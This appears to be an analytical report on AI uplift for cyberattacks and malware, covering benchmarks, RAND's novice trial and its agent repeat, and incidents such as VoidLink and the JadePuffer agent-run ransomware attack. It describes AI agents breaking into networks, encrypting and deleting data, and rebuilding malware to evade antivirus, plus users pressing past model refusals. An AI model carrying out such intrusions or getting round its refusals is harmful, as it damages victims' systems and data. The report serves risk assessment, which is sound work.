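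This also complicates the Shanghai comparisons. Switching thinking on changes how a model reasons, but it also makes the model write much more before each action, which takes more computation. On CyBench, the researchers limited the number of messages but not tokens. A fairer test would let the non-thinking version use the same total number of tokens, perhaps over several attempts. Without such a test, the five pairs show that longer reasoning helps with security puzzles, but not whether the gain comes from better reasoning or just more of it.

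*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm had the models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness (the software that carries out an agent's commands) then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The ranking therefore partly reflected the software around the models as well as their abilities.

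The Shanghai data also suggest that strong mathematical reasoning does not guarantee skill at hacking. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 70% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, but 8.5% on GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks that often require tools, and zero on PACEbench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking off scored 30% on AIME and 56.4% on GAIA, and it shared the top score on PACEbench.

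The same pattern appears across all 21 sets of results in the tables. Mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.73 with CyBench scores but only 0.47 with PACEbench scores, while GAIA scores have a correlation of about 0.89 with both. These figures cannot isolate the effect of tools, because many of the models are closely related and GAIA also requires reasoning. Still, mathematical reasoning in 2025 seems to have carried over better to self-contained puzzles than to intrusions.

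Security-specific training is the hardest cause to examine from outside, because developers seldom reveal enough about their training data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Digital Watch reports this only as a possibility. METR's results give the idea some support, since they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software tasks, close to the institute's 4.7 for security. But developers could have been adding training in both areas at once. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would compare two versions of one model, trained alike except that one was given no security tasks.

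A model may also score well because it read about older vulnerabilities during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, but only 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI rebuilt the test because the original had become too easy, so the new tasks may also be harder.

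On this evidence, better reasoning probably does improve a model's ability to carry out attacks, but the model also has to handle tools well and have a large enough budget to keep trying. The December results don't help separate these causes, because the two Astra models may have improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three.

### Intrusion and malware

These tests mainly measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Shanghai AI Lab states that it did not evaluate malware generation because it lacked the time and resources. The AI Security Institute's narrower tasks test skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, while its cyber ranges measure how far a model gets through a simulated network.

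The code that a model writes in such a test usually has to work only once, on a machine that the model can examine and attack repeatedly. Most malware has to run unattended and unnoticed on many computers that its author has never seen. Irregular tested evasion, which is close to the skill of going unnoticed, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 85%. Models can therefore improve a lot at writing exploits while barely improving at avoiding detection.

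Intrusion scores could also understate how much models help malware writers. Much malicious software is simple and consists partly of routine components, which Codex could already write in 2021. A model that fails halfway through a 32-step attack may still write a short program well. In some attacks, a capable agent might also reduce the need for malware, because it can issue commands itself where a person would have needed a program.

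The tests don't involve a novice either. Specialists set up the machines, chose the harness, wrote the instructions and, for Zero Energy, had the safeguards switched off. An unskilled user would have to manage much of this alone. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are evidence of what the model can do when experts run it, but they don't measure how much it would help a novice.

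## The RAND trial with 157 people and its repeat with AI agents

The AI Security Institute's first research on language models, done with the consulting firm Trail of Bits, found that they could help novices with some malicious tasks, according to Verdict. The institute later commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial measuring how much models help novices. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found little clear evidence that the models helped. Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a second study, in which AI agents solved all of the trial's challenges.

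### How the trial worked

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, in exploiting operating systems, and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave half of them access to AI and used the other half, who had none, as control groups. It also divided participants into tiers by skill, ranging from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in security. RAND wanted to study attackers below expert level because there was little good evidence on how much AI helps them.

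The main test had three attack chains, some much harder than others. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise whose questions together covered an attack from start to finish. Participants had eight hours for them. The AI groups used leading models of 2025 as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five can work through intermediate steps before they answer, so the trial tested the third premise of the argument about malware, that people with limited skill can make use of a reasoning model's ability.

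### What the trial found

Aguirre and colleagues generally found no statistically significant uplift from AI in completing a whole chain in any skill tier. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. For technical participants, the gap was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the finishers in each group may still differ. If AI helps some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI will be less skilled on average, and the speed-up will look smaller than it is. If slow AI users tend to give up, the speed-up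 will look larger than it is.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, and did less for the later steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of novices get past the opening questions without AI and 80% with it, and that 60% of those who get past them finish the chain in either case. AI then raises completion from 30% to 48%, even though it doesn't help with the later steps. On a harder chain, where only 2% of those who get past the opening questions finish, the same help raises completion from 1% to 1.6%. Help with getting started can therefore make a visible difference on an easy chain and almost none on a hard one, which is roughly the pattern RAND observed.

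*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small study of novices learning through capture-the-flag exercises, also found that AI lowered the barrier by helping beginners get oriented. In the harm formula, such help would mostly increase the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

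Safeguards hindered some participants but rarely seem to have stopped them. Half of the roughly 78 participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on, and it probably understates how much they could have helped without them.

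### Why an 18-point gap can be insignificant

Luck has a large effect on percentages in small groups. In a group of 26, each person counts for almost four percentage points, so a few unusually able or tired people can produce a sizeable gap between groups. Statisticians account for this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. If the interval for the difference between groups includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, because the data are compatible with no effect.

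The numbers in this example are an illustration and not RAND's data. Suppose that each novice group had 26 people, and that 30% finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 26 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.26

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 18 ± 26, or about −8 to +44 percentage points. AI might have slightly lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it.

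Larger groups narrow the interval, but slowly. If the completion rates stay at 30% and 48%, the results are:

| Novices in each group | 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 26 | −8 to +44 |
| 39 | −3 to +39 |
| 55 | 0 to +36 |
| 110 | +5 to +31 |

With the 157 participants divided evenly between AI and no AI, three equal skill tiers would give groups of about 26, and two would give groups of about 39. Neither size is large enough. The margin of error also depends on the completion rates. If only 5% had finished without AI and 23% with it, the margin in groups of 26 would shrink to about 18 points, the same as the difference between the rates, so the result would be on the edge of significance.

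A trial can also be too small to reliably detect a real effect. In the illustration, if the true uplift were 18 points, a trial with 26 people in each group would have only about a 27% chance of a significant result. To raise that to 80%, RAND would have needed about 110 novices in each group, more in total than the 157 people who took part. The non-significant result on the easiest chain is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

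The claim that novices benefit more than technical people is even less certain, because it compares two uncertain uplifts. If the technical groups also had 26 people each, with completion rates of 60% and 65%, the difference between the two uplifts would be 13 points, with an interval from about −24 to +50. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe the evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited.

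The failures on the harder chains are much more informative. For example, if 2 of 78 people with AI had finished a hard chain, the true completion rate would very probably be below 9%. Any help the chatbots gave was not enough to get people through a difficult attack in the time allowed.

### The repeat with AI agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using two Claude models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6.

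| | Trial, September 2025 to January 2026 | Repeat, published in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Chatbot that answers questions | Agent that carries out the attack |
| Role of people | Did the work, with or without advice | Wrote simple prompts and dealt with stuck processes |
| Time | Eight hours to work on the challenges | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Solved |
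| Cost of using the models | Not a measured outcome | Under $20 for all the challenges together |

The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. They acknowledge that some people would find the installation daunting, but expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps.

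The difference in results is far too large to be due to chance. But the repeat changed both the models and the way they were used, so we can't tell how much each contributed. To separate the two, RAND would have needed to run Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent or give novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. Agents were also in use before 2026. The espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, while the trial was still running, depended on one.

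In one run, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about real attacks, since an agent could cheaply finish a break-in that the victim had not fully cleaned up. The time and cost of that run therefore don't apply to an attack that starts from scratch. The report that the models solved every challenge also shows only that they can succeed, not how often they would over many attempts at each challenge.

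The most important gap in the repeat is that it involved no novices. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should focus on what human users can do with a model. The repeat measured what an agent could do, and RAND inferred the uplift from that. The inference is reasonable because a novice could write prompts that need no knowledge. But the researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when a process was stuck. A novice might give up at that point or not notice that anything was wrong.

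RAND could test the inference with far fewer people than the original trial needed, because large effects are easy to detect. If none of ten novices finished a hard chain without AI and nine of another ten finished it with an agent, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 8,000 trials.

There is already some evidence from real attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that the hacker breached 14 companies while the agents did the routine work. (Codex here is OpenAI's newer programming agent, not the 2021 model.) But the hacker left serious gaps in his own work, so the agents had not made him competent at everything an attack requires.

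### From advice to action

A novice who attacks a system with a chatbot's help has to describe the situation, work out how to apply the chatbot's suggestion, run it, and decide which part of the result to report back. In any exchange, the novice may leave out an important detail or mistake a failure for a success. Novices also struggle to notice a chatbot's mistakes, as Hamin and Scott observed in 2023. An agent runs the command itself and reads the whole error message, so a better model's ability to recover from mistakes no longer depends on how well the user reports them.

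Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes modern AI systems as universal advisers for people who want to do harm. The trial suggests that in 2025, novices made little progress on difficult attacks with advice alone. If the repeat with AI agents is a good guide, systems that can carry out attacks themselves are the greater danger.

Research in biology offers two explanations for why good models can be poor advisers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models helped a great deal, but they often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were sometimes holding them back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, point to the advice. They and a co-author analysed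 transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong method. Models from 2026 did better.

If the chatbot's advice was at fault, a newer chatbot would help novice hackers a lot, but if the problem was passing information back and forth, they would gain much less until they switched to an agent. RAND's two studies are consistent with both explanations.

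AI agents can help skilled users more than weaker ones. At NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams competed without them. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained considerably from agents, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. RAND's novices showed the opposite pattern. The less skilled teams at NeuroGrid may have steered their agents badly.

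The contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, despite its size, because nobody assigned teams to use AI. Teams that entered with agents may have differed from the others in experience or commitment. The analysis also left out teams that never attempted a challenge, which were 28% of the registered human-only teams and 23% of the AI teams, according to figures in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

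A novice with an agent can also make up for some lack of skill by paying for more tokens. The AI Security Institute found gains of up to 59% when it raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, and these gains required no particular technical skill from the operator.

### Why human trials date quickly

RAND's trial was out of date by the time RAND published it on 28 May. The newest models that participants used dated from August 2025. Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, the month after the trial ended, and by publication models already had the April 2026 capabilities described in the repeat. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about fourfold between August and the end of May.

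Some of this delay is unavoidable. Researchers have to fix the tasks and tools in advance, recruit people, give each of them hours to work, and then analyse and review the results. If they change the model halfway through, they can no longer treat everyone with AI as one group. A benchmark has none of these constraints, so RAND could rerun its challenges soon afterwards, but only by leaving out human participants.

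METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests a design that may stay useful for longer. The researchers gave participants the same programming task and eight hours of active working time, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not involve hacking, but its design would suit release decisions because it measures what a new model adds to one that people already have. That is closer to the marginal risk of releasing the model than a comparison with no AI. However, a developer would have to run the trial before release, when every week of testing delays the product.

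### Easier tasks for less skilled attackers

Almost everyone failed RAND's harder chains, so those chains could not reveal a small amount of help. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, used eight tasks that novices could realistically attempt. "Script kiddie" is security slang for an opportunistic attacker with little skill, who typically depends on other people's code. The researchers designed the tasks for such attackers and had experts check that each step was feasible. Thirty-eight novices then made 101 attempts, either with code written by mid-2025 language models or with only the internet.

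Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), which is a statistically significant difference. They also completed more steps than the other group in seven of the eight tasks. If the code had made no difference and each task was equally likely to favour either group, at least seven tasks would favour the code group about 3.5% of the time.

A second analysis was less conclusive. Che and colleagues calculated an effect for each of the eight tasks and combined them. They estimated that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval runs from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%. Che and colleagues say this probably reflects the small number of tasks. That is plausible, but having so few tasks also leaves some doubt about whether the benefit would carry over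 to others.

Weaker performers gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain might have happened without the code. If the researchers identified weak performers by their results without it, some of those people had just been unlucky and would probably have improved on their next attempt.

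Che and colleagues found a significant effect with 38 people, while RAND mostly did not with 157, partly because the two studies counted different things. RAND's main measure recorded only whether a person completed a whole chain, so someone who got stuck at the last question counted the same as someone who never started. Che and colleagues counted steps, which captures partial progress. They also gave participants finished code, so nobody had to get a useful answer out of a chatbot. But the gain was modest, at 0.88 of a step, and getting one step further doesn't mean a person can complete an attack.

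The models in this study seldom refused, whereas half of RAND's AI users encountered refusals. The two studies presented their requests differently, so the difference is weak evidence of whether safeguards were improving or getting worse. Most of the ten models that Che and colleagues tested produced functionally complete code, a clear change from 2021, when OpenAI found that Codex was poor at producing complete malicious programs.

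### Targets that don't fight back

RAND's challenges used passive targets with no defenders, so an attacker who failed lost only time. On a monitored network, a failed attempt could trigger an alarm and end the attack. This is a particular risk for a novice using an agent, who may not realise that the agent's activity is easy to detect. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests are expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure.

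Passive targets are a fairer model of neglected computers, which nobody watches or updates. In RAND's strongest claim, Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". But a novice who points an agent at a real system can't be sure that the system has a usable flaw or that another hour of trying is worthwhile.

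All three studies also tested attacks on targets rather than malware development. RAND's challenges covered networks, operating systems and vulnerabilities, but none required writing a lasting malicious program. They are still relevant to malware because script kiddies used to need a skilled programmer to prepare the code for even a known vulnerability, and Sperisen and colleagues observe that Claude Code can now write and run such code on demand. An agent could therefore replace part of what unskilled criminals buy from others.

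A full malware project is harder to hand over to an agent, because agents work best when they can check whether they have succeeded. In a capture-the-flag exercise, finding the flag shows that the agent has succeeded. Someone who writes a spying program may not learn for weeks whether it has stayed hidden on other people's computers, and may never learn why it was caught. Agents will probably help novices less with keeping malware hidden than with tasks where the agent can check the result immediately. GPT-6 Astra's results in Irregular's tests fit this expectation, since it did much worse on evasion than on exploits.

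## AI-written malware found in use

Real incidents have no comparison group, unlike RAND's trial, so investigators can see what an attacker did with AI but have to guess what the same person would have managed without it. But incidents involve working malware and real motives, which the trial lacked. They can give some idea of whether AI supplies skills that attackers don't have or mostly saves time for those who do.

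### A seller who apparently could not program

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that someone in Britain had used Claude to write and sell ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The seller had advertised on underground forums since at least January. The program alone cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

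Anthropic judged that the seller depended almost completely on Claude and could not have written or repaired the main components alone. But its investigators considered the malware capable and saw it become more sophisticated as the seller kept giving Claude instructions. Few public incidents fit the claim that AI lets unskilled people write malware as well as this one does.

The evidence that the seller lacked skill is indirect, because Anthropic could see what the seller asked for but not what the seller could do. The same publication describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code, so heavy reliance on a model is weak evidence of incompetence. The seller's questions may have given Anthropic better evidence, but it hedged its conclusion with words such as "apparent" and "seemingly".

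Anthropic named no buyers or victims of the British seller. But copies of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic took the uploads as a sign of possible attacks, although developers also upload their own malware to see whether antivirus programs detect it.

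The seller also had business skills of its own, or at least knew what a criminal business requires. It sold the products in price tiers, with video demonstrations and a claim that they were for education and research only. Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that such commercial work matters more in this trade than programming does. If Anthropic is right about the seller, AI let someone with business skills enter the market as a supplier, and buyers would not have needed to use AI themselves. Anthropic banned the account, which cut the seller off from Claude but not from the code Claude had already written.

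Anthropic (2025) describes another criminal from the same period, who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Instead of using ransomware, the criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic calls this person sophisticated, so the case is better evidence that AI helps one capable criminal do the work of several than that it helps a novice carry out such attacks.

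### One expert in place of a team

VoidLink is a large set of malicious tools for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), one person built it by directing a commercial AI programming tool from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and had a first working version within about a week. When the security company Check Point revealed VoidLink in January 2026, its researchers thought that a coordinated team had spent months on it. They learned how it was made from internal files that the developer then accidentally exposed.

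The plan in the files divided the project among three imaginary teams. Check Point Research says the work would normally have taken 30 weeks. If that figure comes from the plan's schedule, which the AI agent wrote, it is a model's estimate and doesn't measure how much AI sped up the work.

VoidLink reached more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week, or over 12,500 lines a day. Someone reading for 12 hours a day would have had to check more than 17 lines a minute to keep up. The developer can hardly have examined all of it closely, and must have contributed mainly by deciding what to build and judging whether it worked. Check Point Research credits the result to deep security knowledge and disciplined use of the AI tool.

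AI greatly reduced the time needed to write VoidLink, and the money if the alternative was to pay a team, but the case doesn't show that someone without security knowledge could have produced it. Many people have the knowledge to design such a project but could never recruit three teams of programmers, and they could now produce advanced malware.

### Why 22,331 files are not 22,331 attacks

The security company Arctic Wolf tried to measure AI-assisted malware more broadly. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it found 22,331 distinct files in several malware collections that matched its rules for signs of AI. Most of the signs were traces in the code, such as tutorial-style comments, file names containing "deepseek" or citation markers left over from an AI web search. Other rules detected programs that call a language model while they run. Arctic Wolf concluded that people who previously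 lacked the skill to build malware had done so with AI.

The count can't be converted into a number of attacks. A file may be in a malware collection because it infected someone, or because a researcher, a student or its own author uploaded it. An author can ask a model for 100 slightly different versions of a program without attacking anyone, while a single file can infect thousands of computers. Arctic Wolf also found programs that couldn't have harmed anyone, because the model made them depend on a component that doesn't exist and they fail as soon as they start.

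The rules can also wrongly flag code by a person who writes long comments, and they miss AI-written code whose author has removed the traces. VoidLink's quality had suggested a professional team, and Check Point's researchers learned of the AI's role only from the leaked files.

Arctic Wolf says that conventional antivirus programs didn't flag 39% of the files, or about 8,700, when it collected them, and suggests that their authors were evading detection or had built something new. This is plausible for some of the files. But antivirus programs also correctly ignore harmless files, and may ignore broken ones, so we can't tell from the percentage how much working malware got through.

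The company linked only 1.4% of the files, about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks, and attributed the vast majority to unknown or less skilled people. Unknown and less skilled are very different categories, because an unknown author may be a beginner or an expert who left no clues.

Arctic Wolf's closer examination of 92 samples is more useful for judging skill. The samples include several generations of a commercial password stealer, whose developers used AI for the basic structure and then refined it themselves. Other samples were clumsy or wouldn't run, and Arctic Wolf attributes them to novices who keep asking AI and failing until something works. That interpretation is reasonable, but we can't tell from a broken file whether its author eventually succeeded or gave up.

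Much of the material came from DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1 appeared in January 2025. The timing alone doesn't show that better reasoning caused a surge in malware. Arctic Wolf attributes the model's popularity to its low cost, built-in web search and good Chinese, as well as its improved abilities. Rules that detect DeepSeek's traces would also produce more matches once people began using DeepSeek, even if the total amount of malware stayed the same.

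### An exploit for an unknown flaw

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the criminals behind the exploit that Google announced in May 2026 as prominent, and says they had joined forces to plan a mass attack on users of a popular administration tool. Google's staff told the tool's maker about the flaw and think they may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with the exploit. The exploit also worked only for an attacker who already had a valid login.

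Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence is stronger for the writing than for the finding. The code had the neat layout and explanatory comments typical of language models, and it included an invented severity score. These features indicate that a model probably wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to do the rest. Google also points out that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, which makes it more likely that a model helped find it but doesn't prove it.

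If a model did find the flaw, these experienced criminals gained the ability to find new vulnerabilities, as well as speed. Hughes and colleagues note that new vulnerabilities have rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which lacks research money and skills. Academics, security companies and government agencies have usually found them. An established group with this ability would no longer have to wait for others to publish or sell a vulnerability.

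State groups appear to be using AI for the same purpose on a larger scale. Google saw a North Korean group send AI thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an AI agent carried out most of a ransomware attack on a company's database server. Researchers at the cloud security firm Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer and called the attack the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code and once fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

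The agent also made the extortion nearly pointless by displaying the encryption key once without saving or sending it. The victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the note matches a well-known example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark can't tell whether the model copied the address from its training data or the operator controls the wallet.

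According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, a human operator still chose the victim and set up the servers that controlled the attack and were meant to receive the stolen data. The agent used an administrator's password that it had not found during the attack, so the operator had probably obtained it earlier.

Clark concluded that the skill needed to run ransomware "has dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent". Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, is more sceptical in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). He stresses that a human directed the agent, and considers that person an amateur because of the lost key and the missing payment details.

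The two views are more compatible than they seem. If Walton is right about the operator, an amateur destroyed a company's data with an agent's help, which is strong evidence that agents make it easier to cause damage. It is much weaker evidence that they make it easier to profit, because that requires a working key and an address the criminal controls. The difference matters little to the victim, but criminals who don't get paid have less reason to continue. According to Sysdig, this operator did continue, and later used ransomware to destroy trained AI models, which can cost more than $500,000 each to replace.

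The mistakes also fit the earlier observation that agents do best when they can check their own work. The failed login produced an immediate error, and the agent corrected it within seconds. Losing the key produced no error, because the encryption had succeeded. An experienced criminal would have known to check for the key, but an amateur might not have thought of it.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes two other cases from the same summer as JadePuffer. In one, a lone hacker did weeks of work in 72 hours, according to the security firm Sygnia. The other was a bank fraud in Mexico that relied partly on AI-generated malware. Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks still contained basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and prompts left in the malware.

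### Speed or new abilities?

AI developers used to say that their models mainly helped criminals work faster. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. By March 2026, Google was reporting that attackers' use of AI was beginning to change. Kutscher (2026), in *New Mandiant AI security report*, says that attackers first used AI to save time on tasks such as writing phishing emails and fixing code. By the end of 2025, some had built language models into malware so that it could generate code on demand.

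Anthropic has gone further. A heading in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The document covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these five:

| Operator | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, mainly European parties, media and think tanks, and their software suppliers | Internal access to at least 14 |
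| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies in several industries | In one breach, data on about 200 customers of a software provider |
| Operators linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Email records from at least eight organisations |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations worldwide | Several break-ins, and more than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in one month |
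| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stolen customer keys, but no access to the unreleased Claude model that the criminal wanted |

Anthropic says the activist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian operators each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It also says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched machines and deceptive emails, as attackers did before AI.

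These statements are compatible because developers who said that attackers had gained no novel capabilities were talking about techniques, while the claim about unskilled attackers is about what individuals can do. Searching an unfamiliar company's network for valuable data is an old technique, but it is a new ability for a criminal who couldn't do it before. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates often left such details to the agent and may not have understood the systems they had entered. Its recent cases suggest that unskilled attackers can now do more than they could before.

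These cases don't measure uplift, however, which Anthropic describes as the extra harm caused with AI compared with without it. Anthropic has no record of what these people could do before. The activist built specialised tools and found a previously undocumented flaw in website software, with Claude's help throughout. A beginner could have done this with that help, but so could an experienced programmer in a hurry. One of the two undergraduates had already interned at a security company, so that group had some skill to begin with.

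Anthropic adds that humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The investigators found no malicious hacking with the company's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, so the cases involved only its less capable ones.

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would make attacks easier for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and political activists, mainly by helping them gain access to systems and gather information. In May 2025, it considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. JadePuffer doesn't contradict that forecast, because the attack was highly automated but not advanced. Some of Anthropic's 2026 cases come closer to contradicting it. Agents working for the activist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the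 criminal who attacked AI companies ran for hours or days at a time with little supervision, although people still chose the targets.

### What criminals tell one another

By contrast, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account, in forum posts up to December 2025, of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. They searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms, which returned almost 98,000 threads, and read 3,203 of those threads closely.

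They also found little evidence that chatbots made for criminals worked. The apparent developers of one widely reported product complained about its frightening reputation and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". When a forum user explained how to use DeepSeek to disguise malware, another joked that such work would let a threat analyst go home after an hour.

The study's count of threads about someone overcoming a barrier with AI does not answer the question about novices. The researchers had a language model sort the threads, and it marked only 106, or 0.1%, as fitting that description. When they checked, they found that the model had chosen the wrong category almost every time, so they did not rely on these figures.

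Hughes and colleagues argue mainly from a lack of evidence. AI is fashionable, and anyone with a reliable way to turn beginners into malware writers could gain money and status by advertising it, so they expected to find many success stories if there were any. Their research method does seem able to detect success, because they found plenty of evidence of AI use in fields such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams.

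But a lack of posts about AI-written malware is harder to interpret. Ransomware sellers have little reason to tell customers that a chatbot wrote their product, and the search terms would not have matched a thread that never mentions AI. The British seller Anthropic reported was advertising on forums during the study period, but the search could have missed those adverts even if the archive had included them. Check Point Research similarly says that experts leave far fewer traces on open forums than people who simply ask a chatbot for malware.

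Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to forums valued the company and sense of identity as much as the technical instruction. A chatbot that teaches programming can't replace these, which may be one reason better models have not produced a large increase in beginners.

*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026), by the security company Rapid7, reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that criminals had not adopted autonomous hacking systems as much as people expected, and were using AI mostly to speed up routine tasks such as writing deceptive messages. JadePuffer's attack followed within weeks. It shows how quickly exceptions can appear, but one attack doesn't refute a finding about what most criminals do.

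### How much ready-made malware already offered

If beginners could already buy malware, rent it or copy it for free, AI may add little. Hughes and colleagues found that sellers often give a program away once it becomes less effective.

The incidents support this argument for some uses of AI and weaken it for others. The argument works well for someone who only wants a copy of a malicious program. If the British seller's customers could have bought comparable ransomware elsewhere, his business added risk only through any difference in price, quality or ease of detection. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with other ransomware, so its case shows that AI can enable someone to become a seller, but not that the seller gave criminals anything they lacked.

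The argument is weaker when attackers need new malware. Old programs are cheap partly because antivirus companies have learned to recognise them. The Russian operators in Anthropic's 2026 cases used agents to monitor whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it when they did. Previously, such a group had to spend time and skilled labour on a replacement after each detection. Beginners using ready-made malware could get similar updates only through a paid service.

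The availability of malware was a good reason to doubt that code-writing models would help beginners much, but it is a weaker objection to agents that also run the attack. A novice who buys a program on a forum must still work out which database matters, why a login failed and what to try next, and may get no further than the first obstacle. JadePuffer's agent did these things for its operator.

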